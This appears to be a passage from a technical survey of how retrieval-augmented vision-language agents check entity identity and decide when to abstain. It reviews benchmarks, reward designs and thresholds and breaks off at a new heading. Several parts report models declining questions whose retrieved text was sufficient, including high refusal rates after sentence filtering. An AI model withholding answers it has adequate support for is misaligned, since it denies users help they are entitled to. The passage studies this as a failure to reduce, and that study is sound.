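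Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied the case in the top row using medical text. Asked about one drug, a system presents clinical evidence about another as if it applied to the first, which the researchers call deceptive grounding. The claims come from real documents and the citations are genuine, so the response can pass every automated check. In a controlled benchmark of 13 models, deceptive grounding occurred in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adversarial conditions. Rates were as high as 86.7% in models with additional medical or biomedical training, and the researchers concluded that specialisation makes the problem worse.

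They also measured a deployed system on 740 drug-disease pairs, where the rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures are a better guide to what a designer should expect than the benchmark's worst case, although they come from a single system. The rate may be higher for new drugs because less has been written about them. If so, other subjects with little written about them, such as a village church, would have the same disadvantage.

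Caruzzo and colleagues then removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but they did not start answering correctly or declining. All the remaining failures were confabulations, or made-up claims. Similarly, if a filter removed the 1720 article in the tourist's case, the agent might make up a different year. A filter for wrong entities therefore needs to be paired with a rule that lets the agent decline.

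As a remedy, Caruzzo and colleagues tested a separate check of whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes one. Measured against human judgements, 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real misattributions (precision), and it flagged 98.7% of all misattributions (recall). At the deployed system's misattribution rate of 7.8%, 1,000 answers would contain 78 misattributions. The check would catch 77 of them, miss one and wrongly flag two or three other answers.

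Precision falls when misattributions are rarer, so the number of false alarms to expect depends on where the precision was measured. If, for illustration, half the answers in the test set were misattributions, a precision of 97.0% would mean that the check wrongly flags about 3% of good answers. At that rate, among 1,000 answers with 78 misattributions, it would flag about 28 good ones, and its precision would be 73%. That may still be acceptable in medicine, but a designer should measure precision on ordinary traffic before relying on the 97.0% figure.

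A check on pictures will probably do worse than this. A question about a drug names the drug, so a program can compare that name with the one in the cited study. The tourist's question doesn't name its subject, so the agent must first identify it from the photograph. If the agent has already accepted the look-alike's name, the attribution check will compare the wrong name with the wrong article, and the two will match.

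### The checks in order

A sensible procedure has four steps, and the agent should finish them before it reads the article for a date.

1. Name the entity from the photograph alone, without any retrieved text, and write down the visible details that point to it.
2. Compare the photograph directly with a picture of each candidate.
3. List the details that distinguish the leading candidate from its rivals, and look for them in the photograph.
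4. Accept the candidate if the details match. Otherwise reject it and fetch more candidates, or treat the entity as unidentified.

The clue experiment gives some reason to name the entity before reading search results. The same kind of clue helped only about half as much once the model had named a wrong candidate. A search result titled with the wrong name, such as "Church of Saint Anne", might have the same effect, though in the experiment the wrong name came from the model, not a search.

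Writing the name down also helps the model recall what it knows about the entity. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on facts about entities the models had already identified correctly. Eleven recalled fewer facts from a picture than the underlying language model recalled from a name. In the worst affected models, they found that a usable representation of the entity formed only in the middle or late layers, after the early layers that help retrieve facts. Copying the output of those early layers from the language model into the vision-language model recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% for copying into random positions.

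The researchers achieved much of the same effect by prompting the models to describe the image, identify the entity and only then answer. Pixtral-Large improved from 56% to 71% and GPT-4o from 73% to 79%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped one point. The text-only models also improved when they had to reason first, so not all of the gain came from naming the entity. These models are old by now, but asking for a name takes little extra compute and gives later steps a name to check.

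The agent should still treat that name as a guess. If the model and the image search independently produce the same name, it is probably right, but both rely on the same picture, so a look-alike can lead both to the same wrong name. If the model can't name the church, which is likely for one in a small village, the agent can still compare candidates in the second and third steps.

Cropping the photograph to the part the question is about helps with the comparison. In an example from Dai and colleagues, searching with a whole picture of football players established only that it had something to do with the England team, but searching with the goalkeeper alone identified Jordan Pickford. The tourist's agent might likewise crop the photograph to the tower, or crop out a more famous building in the background.

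A matching detail is stronger evidence when fewer of the other candidates share it. Suppose the right church certainly has the detail, and a fraction f of the other candidates have it too. Finding it in the photograph then multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate by 1/f. If 80% of the other candidates have a white front, a white front multiplies the odds by only 1.25. If 1% of them have a particular carved coat of arms above the door, finding it multiplies the odds by 100. An image search picks results for their overall likeness to the photograph, so almost every candidate will share its general look, and that resemblance is weak evidence.

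A detail that clearly contradicts the candidate, such as the wrong kind of spire, can outweigh many similarities, but the agent has to allow for other explanations, such as an old photograph or a later rebuilding. A missing detail is weaker evidence, because the coat of arms may be on a side of the church that the tourist didn't photograph. Hong and colleagues compared visible features in much the same way to settle conflicts between sources.

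### An agent trained to compare and reject

Zhang and colleagues' agent, MMAgent-R2, carries out the second and fourth steps within a single model. For the tourist, it would search with the photograph and receive pictures of five churches with their names. The model compares all five with the photograph and either chooses one or rejects the whole batch. If it chooses a church, the name is added to the material for the following turns, and the model can search for text about that church. If it rejects the batch, the search tool returns the next five pictures. By default the model may reject two batches for each photograph, so it can look at up to fifteen candidates.

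After a rejection, the agent looks at more candidates. It has no action for declining to answer, so a tourist who asks about a church that is missing from the knowledge base will normally still get a date as an answer.

The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes eight attempts at each question and learns from those that earn more than the others. An attempt earns 1 for a correct final answer and a further reward for keeping to the required format. What is new is a reward for each decision about a batch:

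- choosing the right entity earns 1;
- rejecting a batch that doesn't contain the right entity earns 0.2;
- any other decision earns 0.

Zhang and colleagues say that this encourages the model to reject instead of guessing, but it does so only when a guess is very unlikely to be right. Let p be the probability that the best candidate is the right one, and suppose that if it isn't, none of the other four is either. The average reward is p for choosing that candidate and 0.2(1 − p) for rejecting the batch. For this decision alone, choosing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is above one-sixth, or about 17%, even if the candidate is almost five times as likely to be wrong as right. The real threshold is probably higher, because rejecting the batch also gives the model a chance to find the right entity in the next one.

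This is reasonable for a benchmark on which a wrong answer costs no more than silence. A designer who wants the agent to be surer could subtract a penalty c for each wrong match. Choosing then pays only if

p / (1 − p) > 0.2 + c

and a required confidence of 90% means setting c to 8.8. Zhang and colleagues did not test a penalty of this kind, and a large one might teach the model to reject everything.

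The table shows results for the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMhops is a benchmark whose questions need three or four reasoning steps. Its comparison questions involve several pictures, and the agent has to identify all of them.

| Share of questions (%) | InfoSeek | E-VQA | MMhops, single picture | MMhops, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right entity ranked first by the search | 53.7 | 15.4 | 50.1 | 32.1 |
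| Right entity among the first fifteen | 80.2 | 37.8 | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Right entity identified by the agent | 63.6 | 28.7 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Correct final answer | 50.2 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 34.9 |

When the right entity was among the first fifteen results, the agent identified it more than three-quarters of the time on both InfoSeek and E-VQA. This is much better than accepting the top result, particularly on E-VQA. Many failures remain, and on E-VQA most of them occur because the search didn't find the right entity. The most important missing figure for judging whether the agent declines when it should is how often it accepted a wrong candidate in those cases instead of rejecting all three batches.

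On E-VQA, the agent answered 53.6% of questions correctly but identified the right entity in only 28.7%, so at least 46% of its correct answers came without the right identification. Parametric knowledge can't explain all of these, because the underlying model answered only 18.8% of the questions correctly by itself before training. In some cases, a text search may have found the right article despite the failed identification. In others, the agent may have picked a wrong entity with the same answer, such as a related moth that lives in the same region. A designer therefore can't infer identification accuracy from answer accuracy, and should measure the two separately.

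To find out which part of the method helped, the researchers trained smaller versions on 26,000 InfoSeek questions, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Version | Right entity identified (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top search result | 53.7 | 40.2 |
| Compares pictures, can't reject | 57.5 | 44.3 |
| Compares pictures and can reject | 58.6 | 45.5 |

Most of the gain came from comparing the pictures. Rejection added about one point, and the model used it 0.59 times per question on average. Allowing a third rejection lowered accuracy to 44.8%, which the researchers attribute to the extra pictures in the model's input. Raising the reward for a correct rejection from 0.2 to 0.3 led to more rejections and lowered accuracy slightly, to 45.2%. These last differences are all below one point and could be due to chance.

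Zhang and colleagues also compare their agent, MMAgent-R2, with MMhops-R1, an earlier agent that doesn't check pictures. MMAgent-R2 scored 50.2% on InfoSeek and MMhops-R1 scored 33.2%, which they take as confirmation that visual checking is indispensable. But MMhops-R1 also used a weaker image search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check. The 5.3-point difference between the top and bottom rows of the table above is a better estimate of what the check contributes. The best earlier system on InfoSeek, which sorted its evidence by text, reached 47.2%, three points below MMAgent-R2.

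### Using thumbnails to check the match

A designer who can't train a model to check that evidence is about the right entity can still give it images to compare. In the system that Dai and colleagues built, the image search returns a small thumbnail with each title and web address. They instruct the model to first compare the thumbnails with the searched part of the photograph, and not to rely on results that don't match. The thumbnails usually contain fewer than 100,000 pixels, so they add little computation.

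The researchers measured the benefit by removing the thumbnails from a finished agent. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 66.1%. The loss was 5.9 points on MMSearch, a benchmark for search with pictures, and 2.0 points on each of two others. Three of the four benchmarks used only 100 questions each, so two points on one of them is two questions, but the average also fell by 2.5 points in a version from earlier in training. These results are for models that had learned to use thumbnails from examples in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, had rewritten the reasoning to include the comparison explicitly.

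It is therefore unclear how much thumbnails help a model without such training. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B with the same tools scored 62.0% on MMSearch, compared with 15.2% when it answered without searching and 77.1% after training. Dai and colleagues didn't test the untrained model with search but without thumbnails, so the gain from 15.2% to 62.0% shows mainly that search helps. A designer can easily test the effect of thumbnails by running the same questions with and without them.

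An agent that has found the right entity can still misread the evidence about it. Dai and colleagues show an agent that correctly identified the musician Dan Reeder from a sticker and retrieved the track lists of two of his records, but named the wrong song as the one on both. An identity check can't catch that mistake, so the agent also needs to check its answer against the retrieved text.

### What strict matching costs

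The safest way to avoid wrong identifications is to accept only very close matches, but the agent will then fail to identify most things. A museum-video system from March 2026 identified 2 of 13 artworks with no false positives, which is 15% coverage and zero selective error.

Thirteen artworks are too few to show that such a system is safe. If the system falsely identifies each artwork independently with probability p, the probability of no false identifications in thirteen is (1 − p)^13, which equals 5% when p = 0.206. A system that misidentified about 21% of artworks would therefore still have a 5% chance of making no false identifications in this test. That 21% is the usual 95% upper bound on the misidentification rate, and it falls slowly as the number of artworks grows.

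| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for two cases is the relevant one because a visitor relies only on the names the system gives. Both names it gave were right, but this is compatible with a selective error of up to 78%. The coverage is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 45%. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. If all thirteen artworks were from one museum and filmed in the same light, the results would be even weaker evidence of how the system performs in other museums.

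Whether strict matching is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false identification does. Suppose a looser rule had named eight of the thirteen artworks correctly and three wrongly, and declined the other two. If a correct name adds 1 point and a wrong name subtracts c, the strict rule scores 2 and the looser rule scores 8 − 3c. The strict rule is better only if c is greater than 2. A tourist who wants to know the age of a church might well prefer the looser rule, but a pharmacist identifying a tablet should not.

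## Rules for when one model should abstain

An agent may identify the right church but find no date for it, or accept the wrong church and find a date it shouldn't give. So it needs a rule for when to answer as well as a check on the entity. The simplest rules leave the decision to the model that writes the answer, or to a small program attached to it. The decision can be based on the model's own judgement, the stability of its answers, a rating of the retrieved text or the activity inside the network. None of the experiments below gave a model only an accurate article about a look-alike, so each rule's effect on the 1720 article is inferred from how the rule works.

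### Telling the model it may decline

The cheapest rule is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to abstain if the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested it by giving models the same questions with four different sets of five passages:

- In the supportive set, every passage comes from the sources that answer the question.
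- In the degraded set, three passages do, and the other two are hard negatives, which the search ranked highly but which lack the answer.
- In the missing set, all five are hard negatives.
- In the misleading set, one passage has had its answer replaced with a plausible wrong one, and the other four are hard negatives.

A model should answer with the first two sets and decline with the last two. Setiawan used 1,000 text questions from two datasets based on Wikipedia, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and could make a misleading set for 532 of them. The three models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each followed five policies:

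- With no instruction, the model only had to answer from the passages.
- The plain instruction told it to abstain if they were insufficient.
- The reasoned version told it to think through whether they were sufficient before deciding.
- The conflict check ran the model a second time without passages. If it then gave a different answer with a confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the system declined.
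- The contradiction check used the same second run, but a separate model tested whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. If one did, the system declined.

The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. A "known" answer is one the model got right when given supportive passages and the plain instruction.

| Policy | Answered, missing (%) | Answered, misleading (%) | Answered, supportive (%) | Known answers withheld, degraded (%) |
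|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 | 2.2 |
| Plain instruction | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 | 8.7 |
| Reasoned | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Conflict check | 0.1 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 55.7 |
| Contradiction check | 0.2 | 14.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |

The plain instruction almost eliminated answers when evidence was missing, but it also led the models to withdraw 378 answers that they had given with supportive passages. Of these, 54.2% had been wrong, so withdrawing them avoided only about 1.2 errors for each right answer lost.

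With misleading passages, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models were instructed to check whether the passages contain enough information, and misleading passages do. Reasoning about sufficiency first made little difference, for the same reason. The rate ranged from 13.6% for one model on HotpotQA to 74.3% for another on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that HotpotQA questions combine several facts, so a swapped answer is more likely to conflict with the rest of the text.

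The last two policies compare the passages with the model's parametric knowledge, but without passages the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly. One of them, Phi-4-mini, declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions in the second run. The conflict check then had nothing to compare, and the share of misleading questions the model answered fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%. When a model did answer from memory, it was often wrong, which caused the system to withhold good answers. Even with supportive passages, the conflict check withheld about half of the known answers. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as policies to deploy. For a village church, a comparison with memory would usually do nothing, because the model has no date to compare.

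Setiawan's misleading passage and the altered texts in QIMG-7 are about the right entity. The plain instruction would probably also fail to make the model abstain when it retrieves the article about the look-alike, since that article appears to contain an answer too. It could fail even more often there, because the tourist's question doesn't name the church. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that vision-language models rarely abstain under standard prompts, and that even simple confidence thresholds do better.

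Larger models have the same faults to some degree. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved text, many models made plausible but unsupported claims when the evidence was insufficient. Models also sometimes declined to answer when the text was sufficient. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, did this in 12.0% of cases on average, and smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to do it more often.

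### Checking whether the answer is stable

A program outside the model can block an answer that looks weakly supported, whatever the model thinks of it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built such a gate from three measurements, each between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the retrieved text. The gate blocks the answer if the support deficit

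S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

is above 0.55. Hintsanen compared this gate with a plain instruction to abstain, and with a combination that declines if either the model or the gate would. The test had 50 handmade items, ten of each of five kinds. The first kind had sufficient text, and the others had no answer in the text, two conflicting sources, related text without the answer, or a demand for a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The table shows the percentage of items on which each system gave a wrong or unwarranted answer.

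| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Hintsanen concludes that neither safeguard is sufficient alone. The table doesn't support this for the two stronger models, because the instruction alone had already removed every such answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate prevented one more error in 50. The gate did better on the ten answerable items, where it blocked none, while the instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o decline one each. Combining the two safeguards doesn't fix this, because the combination declines whenever the model does.

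The better evidence for the gate comes from a second test, which used 100 questions and no retrieved text. GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 questions with the instruction alone, and all 100 with the gate. But C is always 0 when there is no text, so A and P together must reach 1.35 out of 2 before an answer can pass. The test also counted every answer as an error, even if it was true. A designer could get this behaviour simply by making the agent decline whenever a search returns nothing. The combined system makes about 22 model calls per question.

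The gate typically fails when the model gives the same wrong answer consistently. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o got seven of the ten items with conflicting sources past the gate because they chose one source and kept to it. A wrong answer from the look-alike's article would be even harder to catch. Nothing in the article contradicts 1720, so the model would probably give that year in every sample and after every rewording, and the words of the answer would appear in the article. All three measurements would be close to 1, and the support deficit would be close to 0, the best possible score.

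### Rating whether the text is sufficient

A separate model can judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient before the agent relies on it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a text C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. For a question about a birthplace, A′ has to be a place, but it doesn't have to be the right place. The model can therefore judge the text in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

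Text is insufficient to answer a question if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In one example, the question asks which country Ali lives in and the text places him in Paris, which could be in France or Texas. If the text also says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

Given the definition and one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 107 of 115 cases (93%), so its accuracy on similar cases could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort the questions they gave to models that have all since been superseded. They found that models abstain less when they have retrieved text, even though much of that text is insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2%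 for GPT-4o. On Musique, a dataset of questions that require several steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the text as insufficient in 55.4% of cases.

The obvious rule, declining whenever the rater finds the text insufficient, loses many correct answers, because the leading models in the study were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. If a model would otherwise answer every such question, declining a hundred of them loses 62 right answers to avoid 38 wrong ones at the top of that range, and 35 right answers to avoid 65 wrong ones at the bottom.

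Joren and colleagues examined how a model can answer correctly without sufficient text. Sometimes the model learned the answer in training, or it combines one fact from the text with others from training. On a yes-or-no question, it has an even chance of guessing correctly. The rater that judges sufficiency also makes mistakes, so some of the text it rated insufficient was sufficient.

Many of these answers are unsupported in the sense used here, so a designer who wants only supported answers would give them up anyway. Abstaining should also lose fewer correct answers when the question is about an obscure entity in a picture. Chen and colleagues' search agent was right only 11.4% of the time when it failed to fetch the right article.

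To keep more of the right answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, where repeated calls would be expensive, they asked once for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. They then used a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether the answer was wrong from the label and the confidence. The system declines when the combined score crosses a threshold, which the designer can adjust to answer more questions or make fewer errors.

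The model can therefore give a confident answer when the text is insufficient, or withhold a low-confidence answer when the text is sufficient. Combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2 to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the two methods were identical.

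Newer tests distinguish more than two levels of sufficiency. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a 2026 benchmark that grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a model can still infer the answer. Under the rule above, a rater that treats partial support as insufficient discards answers the model could have worked out. Models tested on the benchmark also answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

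### Why a text-only rater passes the 1720 article

Suppose the rater sees the tourist's question, "When was this church built?", and the article about the look-alike, but not the photograph. According to the article, a church was built in 1720. A year is a plausible answer to the question, so the text is sufficient by the definition, and even a perfect rater would judge it sufficient.

Without the tourist's photograph, a rater can't tell which of the two articles is about the right church. Neither encyclopedia entry mentions the photograph, so even the article on the right church doesn't establish which church the tourist means. A stricter rater that objects to one article on those grounds must object to the other as well. It has to accept both the article that gives 1764 and the one that gives 1720, or reject both.

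Suppose that, in the 100-question example with invented counts, a perfect text-only rater makes the agent decline all 25 questions for which the evidence is missing, contradictory or degraded. This assumption is generous, because a text-only rater couldn't detect a blurred photograph. Coverage would fall from 80% to 67%, the same as with a perfect identity check.

| Measure | No check | Perfect text-only rater | Perfect identity check |
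|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Selective error | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Hallucination rate | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Truthfulness score | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The rater could do better than the identity check if the counts were different, but it would still remove none of the twelve wrong answers that came from mismatched evidence.

Rewriting the question to name the church helps only if the name is right, because a wrong name will match the wrong article. The sufficiency check should therefore come after the entity check.

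Another option is to show the rater the picture. *VISPATH* (2026) describes a system that retrieves chains of facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities. A vision-language model writes a statement relating those facts to the image, then judges whether the statement is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the system keeps searching. Such a model could detect that the look-alike's article is about a different building, if the article describes its appearance in enough detail.

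### Filtering out distractors first

A filter can also check for misleading documents before the main model reads them. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) puts a classifier with 149 million parameters, the Sieve, in front of a language model with 8 billion, the Sage. The Sieve reads the question and the five retrieved documents and estimates the probability that the set contains misleading evidence. If that probability is 0.5 or higher, the system declines to answer without calling the Sage. Otherwise, the Sage either answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

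The researchers trained the Sieve on 418 document sets that supported the answer and 396 in which one document gave a conflicting answer. They trained the Sage separately to answer from good sets and decline to answer from insufficient ones. In the tests, some misleading documents replaced the right answer with another, some denied it, and others contained a similar story about a different subject.

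Won and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to 69.4 percentage points over a language model with no training in abstention. The more useful comparison is with a single language model that they trained to decline when its documents were unreliable. In the table, a response counts as correct only if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains for the right reason.

| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy, single model (%) | Accuracy, with filter (%) | Right / wrong answers, single model | Right / wrong answers, with filter |
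|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | 226 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 24 / 13 | 39 / 41 |
| RealtimeQA | 187 | 53.5 | 80.2 | 2 / 6 | 23 / 28 |
| NQ-wiki | 3,297 | 79.2 | 63.8 | 644 / 613 | 592 / 909 |
| WebQ | 2,096 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 353 / 473 | 297 / 645 |
| RAG-Bench | 4,052 | 39.7 | 36.8 | 659 / 2,220 | 574 / 1,995 |
| MedQA | 491 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 45 / 185 | 46 / 140 |
| AstroQA | 289 | 55.0 | 63.0 | 20 / 50 | 13 / 31 |
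| BioASQ | 610 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0 / 287 | 0 / 306 |

The filter raised accuracy on four datasets and lowered it on three. Over all 11,248 questions, accuracy works out to about 60% for the single model and 53% for the filtered system. Wrong answers increased on five datasets, though on RealtimeQA the single model had made few errors only because it declined to answer almost every question.

The pattern is probably related to the Sieve's training on documents returned by Google searches. It helped on both datasets with Google results, NQ-google and RealtimeQA, and hurt on all three with Wikipedia documents. For the medical and astronomical datasets, the researchers adapted it with fewer than 200 examples from each field. Speed is a clearer advantage, since the filtered system was 1.1 to 1.8 times as fast as the single model on all eight datasets.

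The more serious limitation for the tourist is that Won and colleagues define a distracted set as one containing at least one right document and at least one misleading one. If the search returns articles on both churches, the Sieve may detect that 1764 and 1720 disagree. If it returns only the article on the look-alike, the set fits none of the study's categories. The Sieve then has no disagreement to find, and the Sage has a document that appears to answer the question, so the agent will probably reply "1720".

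Removing individual sentences instead of whole sets can make a model decline questions it could have answered. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports an experiment in which the system kept only the three best sentences of the retrieved text. Those sentences still contained the answer in 96% of cases, but the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. The model declined 43% of answerable questions, compared with 13% when it had the full text. The surrounding sentences had apparently helped it recognize that the answer applied to the question. An agent that cuts the article on the right church down to the sentence with the date might also remove the description that confirms which church it is.

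### Reading the model's internal state

A model's internal activity can contain signs of a wrong answer that don't appear in its text. In *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta. They had it answer questions from CRAG-MM, the benchmark for multimodal retrieval, and used another model to mark each answer right or wrong. They recorded the activity in each layer and each attention head (one of the units that determine which parts of the input the model draws on) and averaged it over the words of the answer. For each layer and head, they trained a separate logistic regression to predict the mark from that average.

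The researchers kept the 65 best detectors and averaged their outputs. The system gave its answer if the average probability that it was right exceeded 0.65, and otherwise said "I don't know". They also tried two simpler filters. One had the model judge whether the image contained enough information to answer the question, and the other declined when the model assigned its answer a low probability.

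| Filter | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 5.8 | 73.5 | −0.528 |
| Model's own judgement | 8.0 | 80.2 | 11.8 | −0.039 |
| Probability of the answer (best threshold) | 6.4 | 85.3 | 8.4 | −0.020 |
| Internal-state detectors | 8.2 | 87.3 | 4.5 | 0.036 |

The detectors avoided about 5.5 wrong answers for each right one lost, and made fewer errors than the other filters. The resulting assistant still isn't useful, because it declined seven questions in eight and 35% of the answers it gave were wrong.

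Nakamizo and colleagues chose both the detectors and the threshold using the same questions that produced these figures, so the figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. But the results were largely similar on the private test set of the competition they had entered, where the system answered 8.8% of questions correctly and 5.2% incorrectly.

The experiment used no retrieval, so it doesn't show whether such detectors can recognise an answer from the wrong article. A model's internal activity may look much the same when it copies 1720 from a clear sentence in the wrong article as when it copies 1764 from the right one. A detector might still pick up a weak match between the photograph and the text, but its training examples would have to include articles about look-alikes. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial services don't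 provide. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) mentions a related method that uses only the probabilities of the answer's first word to predict whether a vision-language model should respond.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

A designer can also train the model itself to decline. Joren and colleagues tried the simplest version, replacing the right answer with "I don't know" in some training examples. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. One of them, Mistral 3, could learn to abstain more, but then gave fewer correct answers.

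Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, instead used rewards to train the same Llama model as Nakamizo and colleagues for the same competition. The reward was the truthfulness score, which ranges from 1 for a right answer to minus 1 for a wrong one. The model could easily learn to refuse nearly everything, and its abstention rate reached 90%.

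The reward itself favors declining when the model is likely to be wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. The untrained model was right on about a fifth of the questions, so declining had a higher expected reward for most of them. However, a model that declines too early in training gets no practice at answering, and may never answer questions it could have learned to answer.

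The researchers therefore controlled the order of the examples. They first trained the model to imitate reasoning and refusals written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI. They then began reinforcement learning with about 1,300 easy questions, defined as those GPT-4.1 could answer. The second stage used equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the third used two hard questions for every easy one, as in the competition. The table compares the results with those of the internal-state detectors on the competition's first task, where neither system used retrieval.

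| System | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Truthfulness score | Selective error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state detectors | 8.8 | 86.0 | 5.2 | 0.036 | 37 |
| Staged training | 18.1 | 71.1 | 10.8 | 0.073 | 37 |

The two systems were wrong equally often when they answered, but the trained model answered twice as many questions. Some of the improvement may come from imitating GPT-4.1 rather than from the rewards. On the second task, where the model could search the web, it answered 24.7% of the questions correctly and 12.8% incorrectly, for a truthfulness score of 0.119.

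The team dropped image search because it returned so much irrelevant material that the model sometimes did worse with it. The model thus had little chance to learn when to distrust an article about a look-alike. The reward also depends only on whether the answer is right. Guessing 1764 without evidence gets the same reward as reading that date in the right article, so the training encourages guessing wherever guesses succeed more than half the time. A designer who wanted to discourage guessing would have to include searches that return the wrong entity and reward an answer only if the evidence supports it.

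### Conformal thresholds

Most of these rules produce a score, and the designer has to decide how high it must be. Conformal abstention is a way of setting the threshold that limits the hallucination rate. The designer collects n questions with known answers, runs the agent on them and records each score. Let W(t) be the number of these questions that the agent would answer wrongly if it answered only when the score was above t. The designer then uses the lowest threshold for which

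(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable hallucination rate. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the agent may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The probability that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%.

Adding the next question to the other 999 shows why. At the chosen threshold, at most 50 of these 1,000 questions get a wrong answer, even if the new one does. The lowest threshold that keeps wrong answers to 50 or fewer across all 1,000 can't be higher than the chosen one, so any question answered wrongly at the chosen threshold is also answered wrongly at the lowest one. If the new question could equally well have been any of the 1,000, its chance of being answered wrongly at the lowest threshold is at most 5%, so its chance at the chosen threshold is also at most 5%.

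The argument works for any score, but a poor score will make the agent decline more often. The argument also doesn't limit the selective error, which is the error rate on the questions the agent answers. Limiting it requires a different kind of guarantee, such as the one Geifman and El-Yaniv gave for image classifiers.

The crucial assumption is that new questions come from the same distribution as the thousand used to set the threshold. Suppose that at the chosen threshold the agent wrongly answers 2% of questions when it has evidence about the right entity and 32% when the evidence is about a look-alike. If look-alikes make up 10% of the calibration questions, the hallucination rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If tourists then ask mostly about village churches and the share of look-alikes rises to 40%, the rate becomes 14%, even though the agent and the threshold are the same. An overall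 rate of 5% can also hide the 32% rate on look-alikes, the questions that matter most here.

How well a score works can also depend on the dataset. *Signed but Steerable* compares three scores for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same topic. The table shows the probability that each score ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

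| Score | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, question and passage encoded separately | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Relevance, question and passage read together | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Margin between answering and not answering | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On both SQuAD and MS MARCO, the best score came from a model trained on that dataset, and the same score was the worst on the other dataset. A threshold set on SQuAD would have no guarantee on MS MARCO, and the designer would probably have picked the wrong score as well. The number of retrieved documents can also matter. Won and colleagues trained their system with five documents per question, and its accuracy on NQ-google fell from 79.6% to 66.3% when it received three documents and to 66.8% when it received seven. Nakamizo and colleagues' threshold held up better, but their private test came from the same benchmark as the questions they used to set it.

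For the tourist's agent, the calibration questions should therefore use photographs taken by real users, including some of buildings missing from the index. The designer should collect new photographs after any change to the search tool or the index, since either can change how often the search returns a look-alike. It would also make sense to set a separate threshold for questions where the entity check was inconclusive. The 5% limit would then apply to that group on its own, though the agent might have to decline most of those questions.

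## Having other agents check the answer

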